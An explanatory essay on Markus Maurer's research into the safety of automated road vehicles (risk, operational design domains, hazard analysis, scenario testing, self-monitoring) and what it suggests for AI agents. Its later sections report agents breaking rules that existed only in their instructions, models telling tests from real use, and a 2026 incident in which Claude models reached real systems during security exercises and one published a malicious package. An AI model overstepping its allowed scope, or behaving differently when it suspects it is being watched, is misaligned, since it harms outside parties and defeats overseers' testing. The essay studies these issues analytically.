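# What Markus Maurer's work on automated-vehicle safety offers to the safety of autonomous AI systems

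## Maurer's starting point: acceptable risk in an open world

Markus Maurer, a German engineer and professor at TU Braunschweig, works with his research group on automated road vehicles, especially on how a developer can argue that a vehicle without a human driver is safe enough for public roads. Such a vehicle has to act on partial information in places its developers have never seen, with no driver to correct it. Much the same is true of general-purpose agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to pursue many kinds of task. Vehicle engineers have worked on the problem for longer, so some of their methods may help with agents, though others may fail. Which ones help depends on their details, beginning with what the engineers think "safe" can mean.

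Maurer took his doctorate at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. His thesis, *Flexible Automatisierung von Straßenfahrzeugen mit Rechnersehen* (Maurer, 2000), describes an architecture for automating road vehicles with computer vision, which he tested on public roads in a car called VaMP. He went on to run driver-assistance development at Audi and has held his chair in Braunschweig since 2008. With Chris Gerdes, Barbara Lenz and Hermann Winner, he edited a 2016 volume on the technical, legal and social aspects of autonomous driving. His published work concerns vehicles (see the list of his conference papers at TU Braunschweig), and most of it is joint work with his group.

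The thesis already treats safety as fitting the machine's task to what the machine can do at that moment. Maurer let the degree of automation change during the drive, depending on what the user wanted, how well the system was performing and what kind of road the car was on. Motorways, with their strict rules, allow more automation than other roads, so the car has to recognise which kind of road it is on. His standard for reliability was the attentive human driver. He also remarked that society puts up with thousands of road deaths a year because cars matter so much to it.

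### Safety as the absence of unreasonable risk

Vehicle standards define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk. This is weaker than the everyday sense of no danger at all, so a safe vehicle can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on writing safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The risk that remains once all safety measures are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable.

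Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, break the probability of harm into parts, which makes it easier to see where a developer can intervene. In the case of a collision with a pedestrian, the hazard is latent as long as no pedestrian is near the car. It becomes a hazardous event when the car behaves wrongly, say by failing to slow down, while somebody is close by. Harm follows if neither the car nor the pedestrian manages to avoid the collision. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the car misbehaves, how much of its time it spends near people, and how often a hazardous event ends without harm.

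Developers can reduce all of these, but not to zero, because road traffic is an open context (Maurer's group usually writes "open world"), meaning an environment whose possible situations nobody can list completely at design time. The Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Value-based decision-making* project, which Maurer heads, concludes that any specification of an automated vehicle is incomplete from the outset. In the project's example, taken from driving schools, a ball rolls into the road from behind a parked car. A human driver brakes, knowing that a child may run after it. An automated vehicle brakes early only if its developers wrote a rule for balls or gave it enough general knowledge to get from "ball" to "child". The rule is easy to write once developers have thought of balls, but they can't write rules for situations nobody has thought of.

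The usual response is to restrict where and when the system may drive. Developers design it for a stated set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, called its operational design domain (ODD). In effect, they replace the open world with a closed one, which works only under assumptions, for instance that nobody walks along the motorway. A smaller ODD lowers the risk because the vehicle meets fewer kinds of situation and spends less time exposed to the difficult ones. But the ODD's boundaries remain uncertain. A vehicle can follow a rule such as "no icy roads" only as well as it can assess the road surface, and it can leave its ODD without any signal that it has done so. This is one reason the group also works on monitoring during the drive.

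Restrictions also make a car less useful. A car can nearly always be safer by going more slowly or staying at home, but at some point it is not much use as a car. A workshop page at TU Braunschweig presents this trade-off between mobility and safety as the starting point for the subject, for human drivers as much as for automated ones.

### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

One case lets us put numbers on the trade-off. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments for Automated Vehicle Speed Decisions*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) consider how fast an automated car may go when it passes a large parked vehicle, such as a motorhome, on a city street. The car's sensors cannot see through or over the parked vehicle, and a child could be standing just beyond its front end, about to step out.

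They assume that someone is there every time, and ask for a speed at which the car can still stop. During its reaction time t the car travels a distance vt at its current speed v. It then brakes with deceleration a, which takes a further v²/2a. The sum has to be smaller than s, the distance to the point where car and pedestrian could meet. Solving for v gives the speed limit:

v = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

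They set t to 1 second, which has to cover the whole delay until the brakes respond, not just the time to detect a person. They set a to 6.5 m/s², the lower end of what ordinary passenger cars achieve. The limit is then about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) with 10 metres to go, 3.9 m/s with 5 metres to go, and 0.9 m/s, slower than walking pace, with 1 metre to go.

The limit applies only while the pedestrian could reach the car's path before the front of the car has passed. If d is the distance from the hidden person to that path and u is the person's speed, the condition is d/u ≤ s/v, with the possible collision point still ahead of the car. (If the car gets there first, the pedestrian may run into its side, but driving more slowly would not prevent that.) Sideways clearance therefore helps a great deal. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s that Graubohm and colleagues assume, a car doing 50 km/h would not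 need to slow down once the hidden person was more than about 3.3 metres from its path. The hard cases are narrow streets with oncoming traffic.

Graubohm and colleagues simulated one of those. On a street with a 30 km/h limit, a test vehicle 2.1 metres wide passes three parked motorhomes with 0.325 metres to spare.

| | No special treatment | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
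| Lowest speed limit calculated | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Travel time for the stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The extreme column combines a very slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who sprint. No one would use a vehicle that drove on those assumptions. The moderate column is arguably more troubling, because its values come from standards and the literature, and the car still brakes almost to a standstill at every motorhome.

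Even the slow car carries some risk. In winter a car may manage less than 1 m/s² of braking, which would cut the limit at 10 metres from 6.6 to about 3.6 m/s, and its grip is never fully known while it is in operation. People can run at more than 10 m/s, and children also ride bicycles or jump out of the parked vehicle. Anyone who chooses the moderate values accepts that collisions can happen in cases those values don't cover.

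### Who chooses the assumptions

German law lets drivers trust adults to follow the traffic rules, but not children. Yet even prudent drivers do not slow to a crawl past every parked van. This gap between law and practice has lasted because nobody had to write it down. A human driver who hits a child has to defend one choice of speed afterwards, but the developer of an automated vehicle makes that choice in advance for an entire fleet. The developer has to specify how fast a hidden child is assumed to move, and in doing so decides which children the car could still hit.

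Graubohm and colleagues conclude that this decision is beyond the competence of developers and belongs in a public debate. They see two options: change the streets so that people cannot step out right beside the traffic, or agree openly that some of these accidents will continue. The public can weigh seconds of delay against numbers of collisions, even if it seems unable to settle a braking value itself. But it can do so only if developers disclose their assumptions, and the formula is useful here mainly because developers have to state those assumptions to use it.

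In practice, engineers meet the public's view mostly in the form of regulation, and so far it gives them limited help. Nolte and colleagues reviewed the rules of the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the UK:

- The UN and EU rules define neither safety nor risk. They do define when risk is unreasonable, namely when it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".
- The German ordinance contradicts itself. In some paragraphs a vehicle must not endanger life and limb at all, which, read literally, would forbid every automated vehicle. Elsewhere the ordinance permits the level of risk that is typical of local traffic, and in another place it calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human drivers.
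- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detail to the government.

The careful human driver, Maurer's standard in 2000, has more or less become the legal standard. It does not settle the case of the motorhome. A fleet could be safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous to children near parked cars, and the average would not reveal this. The EU rules do address pedestrians who step out from behind an obstacle, requiring the car to slow by at least 20 km/h before the collision. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some scenarios, since the pedestrian can appear at any distance, however short.

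### What test mileage can prove

To show from the accident record alone that the risk is low, without the argument about assumptions, a developer would have to drive a very long way. Suppose that failures occur independently, at a rate of r per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in n kilometres is then e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the developer needs that chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/r kilometres without a failure.

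The volume that Maurer co-edited contains a version of this calculation for Germany. In 2012 the country had 3,375 fatal accidents in 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one every 210 million kilometres. Showing that an automated vehicle is no worse than human drivers would take some 630 million kilometres without a fatal accident. A vehicle exactly as good as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing that test, and it would have to be about 4.3 times better to have an even chance. If the test allows for some accidents, a vehicle twice as good as human drivers needs about 2.1 billion kilometres for an even chance of passing, with around five fatal accidents over that distance. On motorways, where fatal accidents are rarer, the same vehicle would need 6.6 billion kilometres. Strictly, the test would also have to start again after a change to the system.

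No test programme before release could do this, but driverless fleets in service can. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had covered over 270 million miles (about 435 million kilometres) without a driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks, a difference of 841 crashes, which implies roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. With counts of injury crashes that large, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Waymo (2026) counts crashes regardless of fault.

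Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. That is now difficult to maintain for injuries in the places where Waymo drives, but he still has a point about fatal crashes. At the German rate of 2012, human drivers would have had about two fatal accidents over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. This is only a rough guide, since the rate on American city streets may differ. The fleet added some 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace it would pass 630 million kilometres early in 2027, and 2.1 billion in about five years.

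The record also covers only one ODD. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a snowy country road, or how safe another company's vehicle would be. Quartz also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians over the first 220 million miles. That is encouraging for the case of the hidden child, but the figure does not separate out people who stepped from behind parked vehicles.

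Above all, Waymo could collect this record only by putting cars on the street without drivers, so the record could not have justified the first decision to do so. A developer facing that decision needs evidence that does not depend on waiting for accidents, and Maurer's group looks for it in hazard analysis and scenario-based tests.

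## Hazard analysis and scenario tests

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a rating of each. Developers can do one before the system exists, so it doesn't depend on an accident record. Companies normally keep theirs confidential, so the method is hard for outsiders to judge, but Maurer's group published one in full. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) covers a vehicle that protects road crews on the hard shoulder of German motorways.

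### An unmanned roadworks vehicle

Nobody sits in the vehicle or supervises it. It normally follows about 90 metres behind the crew's vehicle, but closes the gap to about 10 metres where other traffic joins or leaves the motorway. It stops if anything takes it outside its limits.

Stolte and colleagues started from a written description of the vehicle and extracted its functions, such as following the hard shoulder. For each function, they asked how it could malfunction (the vehicle stops following the hard shoulder) and what hazard would result (it drifts into the right-hand traffic lane). A hazard does harm only in some circumstances, so they combined each one with traffic situations to get hazardous scenarios. In one scenario, a convoy of trucks is driving in that lane. The first truck swerves around the vehicle, but the next driver can't see the vehicle in time and clips it. The team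 then rated each scenario and wrote a safety goal (a top-level requirement) to prevent it. The goal for this scenario is that the vehicle must not cross the markings of the hard shoulder.

The rating combines three judgements: how severe the injuries would be (S, from 0 to 3), how often the vehicle is in that situation (E, from 0 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (C, from 0 to 3). Together they determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously the developers must pursue the goal. The published table is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is lower or any score is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

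| Malfunction | Consequence | S | E | C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering goes beyond its specified limit | Vehicle swerves fast across the motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Vehicle stops following the hard shoulder | Vehicle drifts slowly into the right-hand lane, and a car hits it | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Display shows the wrong operating mode | Vehicle moves off when the crew do not expect it and strays into the right-hand lane | 2 | 4 | 1 | A |
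| Vehicle does not react to an obstacle | Vehicle hits a person standing by a stopped car | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |

The rating in the last row depends on the vehicle's operating conditions. The vehicle moves at no more than 12 km/h, so people can usually step aside, and obstacles appear on the hard shoulder only about once a week. The same rating would not apply on a city street, where detecting people is about the most important thing a car does.

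The vehicle changed over several rounds of analysis. The original plan let it enter the right-hand lane to get around obstacles. The team dropped this because it was too difficult with the project's resources, not because of a bad rating. The vehicle then had to stay on the hard shoulder and the entry and exit lanes, at 10 km/h plus a tolerance of 2 km/h.

At first the goal of staying behind the markings had a D rating, which the sensors, control software and actuators all inherited. The team then separated slow drifting from sharp swerving. Within the steering angles that the vehicle needs for its work, it would drift sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, which other drivers can usually react to. At full steering angle it would cut across all the lanes to the guardrail on the far side. So the team added a goal that the steering must never exceed its specified limit. The new goal was rated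 D, and the lane-keeping goal fell to B. Engineers can check a limit on an angle much more thoroughly than they can check software that has to find lane markings in any light.

Even for a task this narrow, Stolte and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios and so lead to an unsafe system. In their own analysis, one safety goal about the anti-lock brakes came up only in a late round, although it was closely related to a goal already on the list. The severity and controllability ratings also rest purely on the experts' judgement, and only some of the exposure ratings have figures behind them.

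A more mechanical search helps with the omissions. For the same vehicle, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, used a database to combine functions, standard types of malfunction and scenes, so that nobody has to think of each combination. People still have to choose these elements, and how finely they divide them affects the ratings. For example, people are on a wet hard shoulder at dusk less often than they are on a hard shoulder in general. If developers describe scenes in too much detail, each scene gets a low exposure rating and hence a low ASIL, although the vehicle is no safer. Bagschik and colleagues therefore kept their scenes coarse.

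### How much risk a measure removes

An ASIL sets how much rigour developers should apply. It doesn't specify the initial risk, how much risk is acceptable, or how much a given measure reduces it. This mattered less for driver assistance, because a human driver could step in and long practice had shown which measures were enough. Driverless vehicles have no such practice to draw on. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, therefore propose that developers estimate the actual risk and explicitly compare it with the accepted risk. If the actual risk is too high, developers specify a measure and repeat the estimate with the measure in place.

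Their example is a driverless van at a pedestrian crossing. The van is specified to use people's distance from the crossing to infer whether they want to cross. If a pedestrian steps into the road some way before the crossing, the van drives on at normal speed, as specified, without any malfunction. Suppose that a fleet of 1,000 vans, each running 22 hours a day, kills one pedestrian a year like this. That is one death in about 8 million hours, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Human drivers in Berlin had one fatal accident with a pedestrian at such a crossing in six years. They drove about 359 million hours a year, so their rate was 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. For the vans to be safer than human drivers, the risk must fall by a factor of about 270.

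The fleet figures are assumptions, and one accident is a very thin basis for the human rate, so the factor means little as an estimate, but it helps show what a remedy has to achieve. Salem and colleagues suggest that the van should infer people's intentions from the whole traffic situation. Even if this new rule were right about every pedestrian, the van would have to detect people and apply the rule correctly in all but about 1 in 270 of these cases (99.6%).

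This is why they separate how much a measure reduces risk when it works from how reliably it works. The ASIL merges the two. The roadworks vehicle's steering limit would do nothing about slow drifting even if it were perfectly reliable. A well-designed rule about pedestrians is little use if the camera often misses them. A measure can also add risk. For example, the van might brake hard when no one is in front of it, and the car behind might run into it.

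### From a sentence to a test

Developers also have to check whether the finished vehicle meets its safety goals. As they cannot drive enough test kilometres before release, they choose scenarios and test those. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the traffic and the surroundings, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. The experts who discuss hazards need scenarios in words, while a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, get from one to the other in stages, and take a single motorway example all the way through:

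- The functional scenario is a sentence: a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve.
- The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives a range for each. "Curve" becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, and the vehicles get positions along the lane. "Follows" becomes a condition, namely that the truck's position is ahead of the car's. Where developers know how often the values occur in real traffic, they can add a probability distribution.
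- The concrete scenario has a single value for every parameter. Developers add the behaviour they expect of the car, and then they have a test that anyone can repeat.

The method lets developers trace each test back to a sentence that the experts agreed on, but it yields far too many tests. Ten values for each of four parameters give 10,000 combinations, before ruling out those in which the truck is behind the car. A realistic truck also needs values for weight, dimensions and engine power. Because the ranges are continuous, the number of possible tests is infinite. Developers can pick representative values and values at the edges of the ranges, but Menzel and colleagues concede that this gives them no way to determine a meaningful test coverage.

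### What a thousand scenes cover

A computer can also generate the sentences. In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) built an ontology, a machine-readable model of the concepts in a field and how they relate. They took the road layouts from the German guidelines for building motorways. The ontology had 284 classes (such as types of lane or vehicle), 762 logical axioms and 75 rules, for instance about when a vehicle can change lanes. From three vehicles on a three-lane motorway in good weather, the program produced 1,016 different scenes. It also produced 652 road set-ups, without traffic, for motorways with two to four lanes. If each set-up allowed about a thousand scenes, there would be about 650,000 scenes with just three vehicles and good weather.

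Such a number is a poor measure of thoroughness because it doesn't reflect what the ontology leaves out. The program found every combination of what was in the ontology, but this version omitted temporary roadworks and roads that deviate from the guidelines. Bagschik and colleagues note that only real-world data can reveal those deviations. The ontology also ignored the size of vehicles, so the program could not place two motorcycles next to one long truck. The total depends on how the program counts, too. Without a step that removed duplicates, it would have been more than three times as large, with no more variety.

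Developers want to know what share of the situations on the road, weighted by frequency and danger, their tests represent. The catalogue lists scenes to test, but not the full set of situations needed to calculate that share. A vehicle could pass all 1,016 scenes and still fail in a situation outside the catalogue that accounts for most accidents. Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* that recorded driving contains only what the test vehicle happened to meet, and doesn't show how much of the operational design domain (ODD) it has yet to meet. The group proposes combining generated scenes, for variety, with recordings, for realism. This should expose gaps in each, but it doesn't measure how much is missing from both.

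### Hazard analysis of AI agents

Several researchers have used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI systems. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations, and then checks each control action against a checklist. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a system whose language models call other software. Its checklist covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short.

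Maurer's group has tried STPA on a driverless car. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) analysed a single hazard, the car getting too close to a pedestrian, and identified 103 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Design limits, such as a sensor that low sun can blind, could cause 55 of these. Most of the others involved hardware or communication faults. Graubohm and colleagues found the search for causes systematic, but they note that the analyst has to supply the initial hazards because STPA does not find them. How to check that an analysis was thorough also remains an open question.

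Both warnings apply to the AI work. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that does research tasks inside a leading AI company. He notes that these companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. For one hazard, the leak of confidential data, he found causes in the model itself and in the people and procedures around it, such as staff who react too late. He concludes that STPA can turn up causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. But his study was a demonstration that traced only one of 18 hazards, all taken from an existing threat model.

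The roadworks team could begin with a list of functions. A general-purpose agent has no such list, so it is hard to see where a complete set of hazards would come from. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that older techniques also struggle because they work best when an accident can be traced to a broken part in a predictable system, whereas an AI system can do exactly what its training led it to do and still cause harm. Their framework is limited to a simple control arrangement and does not yet cover several agents working together or systems that modify themselves. They leave open whether it could apply to AI at or beyond human level.

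The ratings apply less well to AI agents than the search for causes does. Other drivers can brake for a vehicle that drifts at 0.4 metres per second, but if an agent sends a customer's records to the wrong address, nobody gets a chance to react. Many of an agent's actions would get the worst rating for controllability, so that rating would not help distinguish between them.

The steering limit, however, has a close counterpart. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of test tasks for agents in particular fields. In one, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because the rule against this was only in the model's instructions. The cancellation software could have checked the date. Hong and colleagues found that checks outside the model could enforce 74% of the requirements, and that 95% of those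 needed only simple checks. When the rules were only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks. In the airline and similar tasks, a newer model still violated requirements in 20% of runs, down from 52%. As with the steering, developers can put the strictest demands on a simple part and looser ones on the complicated part.

### Scenario tests for agents

Engineers can turn the sentence about the car and the truck into numbers because they agree on parameters such as the radius of a curve. There are no agreed parameters for "sort out my travel expenses". Benchmarks for agents often don't specify the expected behaviour either. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% state no requirements. Another 24% state only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. This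 could improve with time. Vehicle engineers had the advantage of road geometry to build on, but as late as 2021, Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, knew of no agreed vocabulary for scenario tests of vehicles. They also found three different meanings of "scenario" in one software-testing standard.

Developers also need to know how often each situation occurs, to rate exposure and to weight the test results. The roadworks team could investigate how often drivers make emergency stops on the hard shoulder. Nobody has comparable figures for a general-purpose agent across its tasks. Usage logs would help, but they have the same weakness as recorded driving, and people find new tasks for an agent as soon as it can do them. Some users also search for the rare requests that make it misbehave, so a low frequency in ordinary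 use gives little assurance of safety.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each family of closed models, the newest one tested scored highest, and newer models have come out since. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which scores reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six models, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

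These studies measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, not whether it acts on that difference. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and the models might not have considered the question otherwise. They do cite some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. Test results could be misleading in either direction, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing it does is real.

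A car's braking software has this problem only in a weak form. Given the same sensor data, it brakes the same way in a simulator as on the road. In principle, an agent given the same input would also act the same way in a test as in real use, but test tasks differ from real ones in ways a language model can detect. Developers can make the tests more realistic, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

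### Narrow deployments

One reply is that few companies need an agent that does everything. In Hong and colleagues' review, the few benchmarks with checkable requirements are all for agents in a particular field, where the tasks and tools are limited enough to list. An airline can state that its agent must not help with a booking once the customer has flown part of it. It also knows roughly how many cancellations it handles in a week, so it could rate exposure much as the roadworks team did. In industrial maintenance, *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) bases the number of test scenarios of each kind on the machine's known ways of failing and on the tools and data available for it. A machine without vibration sensors gets few or no scenarios about vibration.

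Restricting an agent to a narrow task is like restricting a vehicle to an ODD, and both mean losing some useful functions. The roadworks vehicle was designed not to drive around obstacles, and an airline agent can't book a hotel if it has no tool for that. The restriction has to apply to the agent's tools, not only its instructions. A general-purpose agent with internet access and a command line can still do nearly anything else, even if its instructions mention only flights. The agents in Hong and colleagues' narrow category have access only to the tools for their task.

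A model in a narrow deployment can still recognise tests, and an invented booking may be as easy to spot as any other invented task. But this doesn't affect the checks outside the model. For example, booking software that blocks the cancellation of flights that have already taken place will do so whether or not the model identifies the situation as a test.

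## Runtime self-assessment

A vehicle's capabilities change while it drives, because cameras get dirty, brakes heat up and rain sets in, so no test before release can settle what the vehicle can do at a given moment. A human driver notices that the windscreen is fogging up and slows down. In 2000, Maurer wrote that an automated vehicle needs "a model of itself in order to react responsibly".

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) takes up that sentence and defines two terms. A system's self-representation is the set of explicit models of its own properties, such as its shape, dynamics, hardware, software and capabilities. Self-perception is the process by which the system gains knowledge of its internal state. The data can come from internal sensors, such as a thermometer in the computer, or from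 outward-facing ones. For example, if the camera shows the car drifting sideways although the wheels point straight ahead, the steering may be misaligned. Because the models are explicit, engineers can read them and check them against the vehicle.

### Skill and ability graphs

A vehicle cannot directly measure how well it is driving, so Maurer's group breaks the driving task into skills, which are activities the system has to carry out. An ability is how well the system can carry out one of those activities now, given its own state and the situation. Engineers draw the skills as a graph, with arrows showing which skills depend on which others, and attach requirements to them during development. While the vehicle is driving, the same graph holds a current quality measure for each activity and becomes an ability graph.

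Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles*, follow one branch of the graph for the unmanned roadworks vehicle:

- The safety goal is to keep a safe distance from the left marking of the hard shoulder. For the skill "follow hard shoulder", this becomes a distance of at least 0.28 metres.
- That skill depends on steering control, so the controller may overshoot by 0.28 metres at most.
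- The controller depends on the estimated distance and angle to the marking, so the vehicle has to monitor how uncertain those estimates are, and whether the stated uncertainty is itself too optimistic. It also needs a plausibility check for markings that it detected wrongly or missed.

If low sun dazzles the camera, the estimates become less certain. This lowers the measure for perceiving lane markings, then the one for steering control, and finally the one for following the hard shoulder. Abilities that don't depend on the camera keep their values.

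The measures are hard to combine. Nolte and colleagues give each one a weight, and they record which lower-level measures went into each higher-level one, so that two figures from the same camera don't count as independent evidence. Weighting is dangerous if it lets a high score for the brakes offset a low score for a camera that can't see. Using only the worst measure would be more cautious, but the vehicle might then stop for minor problems. In 2017 the group still regarded how to choose and combine measures as an open research problem.

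### Which actions remain

A quality measure is useful only if it affects what the vehicle does. The 2020 paper expresses this with sets. Let A be all the actions that the vehicle can take by design. A_env contains the actions that the surroundings allow at an acceptable risk, and A_int those that the vehicle's present capabilities allow. The vehicle may choose only from the actions in both:

A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

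In the paper's example, two automated cars approach a junction, both heading straight on. One has lost its view to the rear and has a cyclist riding alongside it.

| Manoeuvre | Do the surroundings allow it? | Do present capabilities allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | yes | yes |
| Turn left, behind another car | yes | yes |
| Turn right | no, it might hit the cyclist | yes |
| Stop gently | yes | yes |
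| Brake hard | yes | no, someone may be close behind |

Two cars reach a junction, each with no view in one direction but otherwise working properly. The first has no rear view and can go straight on as planned. The second has no view to its left, where a whole arm of the junction is hidden, so it may only stop. If a monitor reported only "sensor fault" for both, they would be treated alike, and either the first car would stop unnecessarily or the second would drive into traffic it couldn't detect. The effect of a fault also depends on where the car is going. The car with no rear view can cross the junction, but it shouldn't change lanes on a motorway.

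Nolte and colleagues used this junction as an illustration and did not test it on the road. The example also treats each action as either allowed or forbidden, which is too crude for emergencies. If a child ran in front of the first car, braking hard would surely be right, even with someone close behind. So whether a risk is acceptable has to depend on the alternatives.

Many safety designs use a monitor only to switch from normal driving to a fallback. Nolte and colleagues want the monitor to inform ordinary decisions too, so that a vehicle with a fault can carry on with the manoeuvres it can still do safely. They would still keep the fallback. Choosing a manoeuvre can take seconds, which is too slow for a critical fault, so the vehicle may also need a separate layer that reacts much faster.

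A vehicle with full redundancy would still need to assess itself. Its duplicate systems would use different sensors, computers and algorithms that check one another, so if one part failed, another would take over and the vehicle would drive as well as before. But it would still have to check whether it was inside its ODD and how close it was to leaving. To do this, it has to predict its own movements using models of its shape and dynamics, and judge whether it can still respond to what is around it. For example, three working cameras don't help in fog that none of them can see through. According to Nolte and colleagues, full redundancy would remove the need only for the models of the system's own architecture and related requirements such as timing. They also doubt that anyone would pay for it.

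### Prototypes

There is little published evidence on how well runtime self-assessment works in practice. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe how engineers chose the quantities to monitor on four prototype vehicles for city traffic. The engineers specified and documented connections in the software for a range of functions, but they left open the thresholds at which a value should count as misbehaviour and found no simple way to include the vehicle's responses in their process. The paper's lessons are about how engineers can work together, and it gives no figures on whether the monitoring made the vehicles safer. Schubert, Loba and colleagues also point to similar monitors at Zoox and Waymo, but know of no public account of how those companies choose what to monitor.

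In one of their examples, a vehicle at a pedestrian crossing should monitor how likely it is to miss a pedestrian, but it can't count the people it has missed. Engineers therefore use substitute measures, such as how much several trained networks disagree, the weather, or the time of day. If a vehicle relies on a learned component, part of its self-assessment may come from that same component, although the weather and the time of day are independent of it.

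### How well agents predict their own success

For a general-purpose agent, nearly all of the self-assessment may come from the learned component. If a user asks whether the agent can do a task, the answer comes from the same language model that will attempt it. The answer is usually not based on a list of abilities, and there is usually no figure like 0.28 metres to compare it with.

Agents' estimates of their own success tend to be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information at that point. This difference was not always significant.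 Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

*Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested on command-line tasks was overconfident, with predicted success exceeding actual success by 13 to 41 percentage points. On the harder of two benchmarks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success fell. This is a flaw in a monitor, because self-assessment matters most near the limits of what a system can do.

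Training can help a model predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This made its estimates useful early in a task without harming its success rate. But the model mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at a given task would go wrong.

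### Two incidents in 2026

An agent that misjudges a task usually does poor work, but misjudging where it is can be much worse. In September, the American AI company Anthropic (2026) published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In vehicle terms, they had left their operational design domain (ODD).

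There was plenty of evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package where outsiders could install it. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, and they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the task, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% of the output as real. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address whether the rest was real.

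The company then replayed the episode with stronger evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real, just before committing to its plan, rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from using the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

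Anthropic at first explained the incidents by saying that the models believed everything was simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

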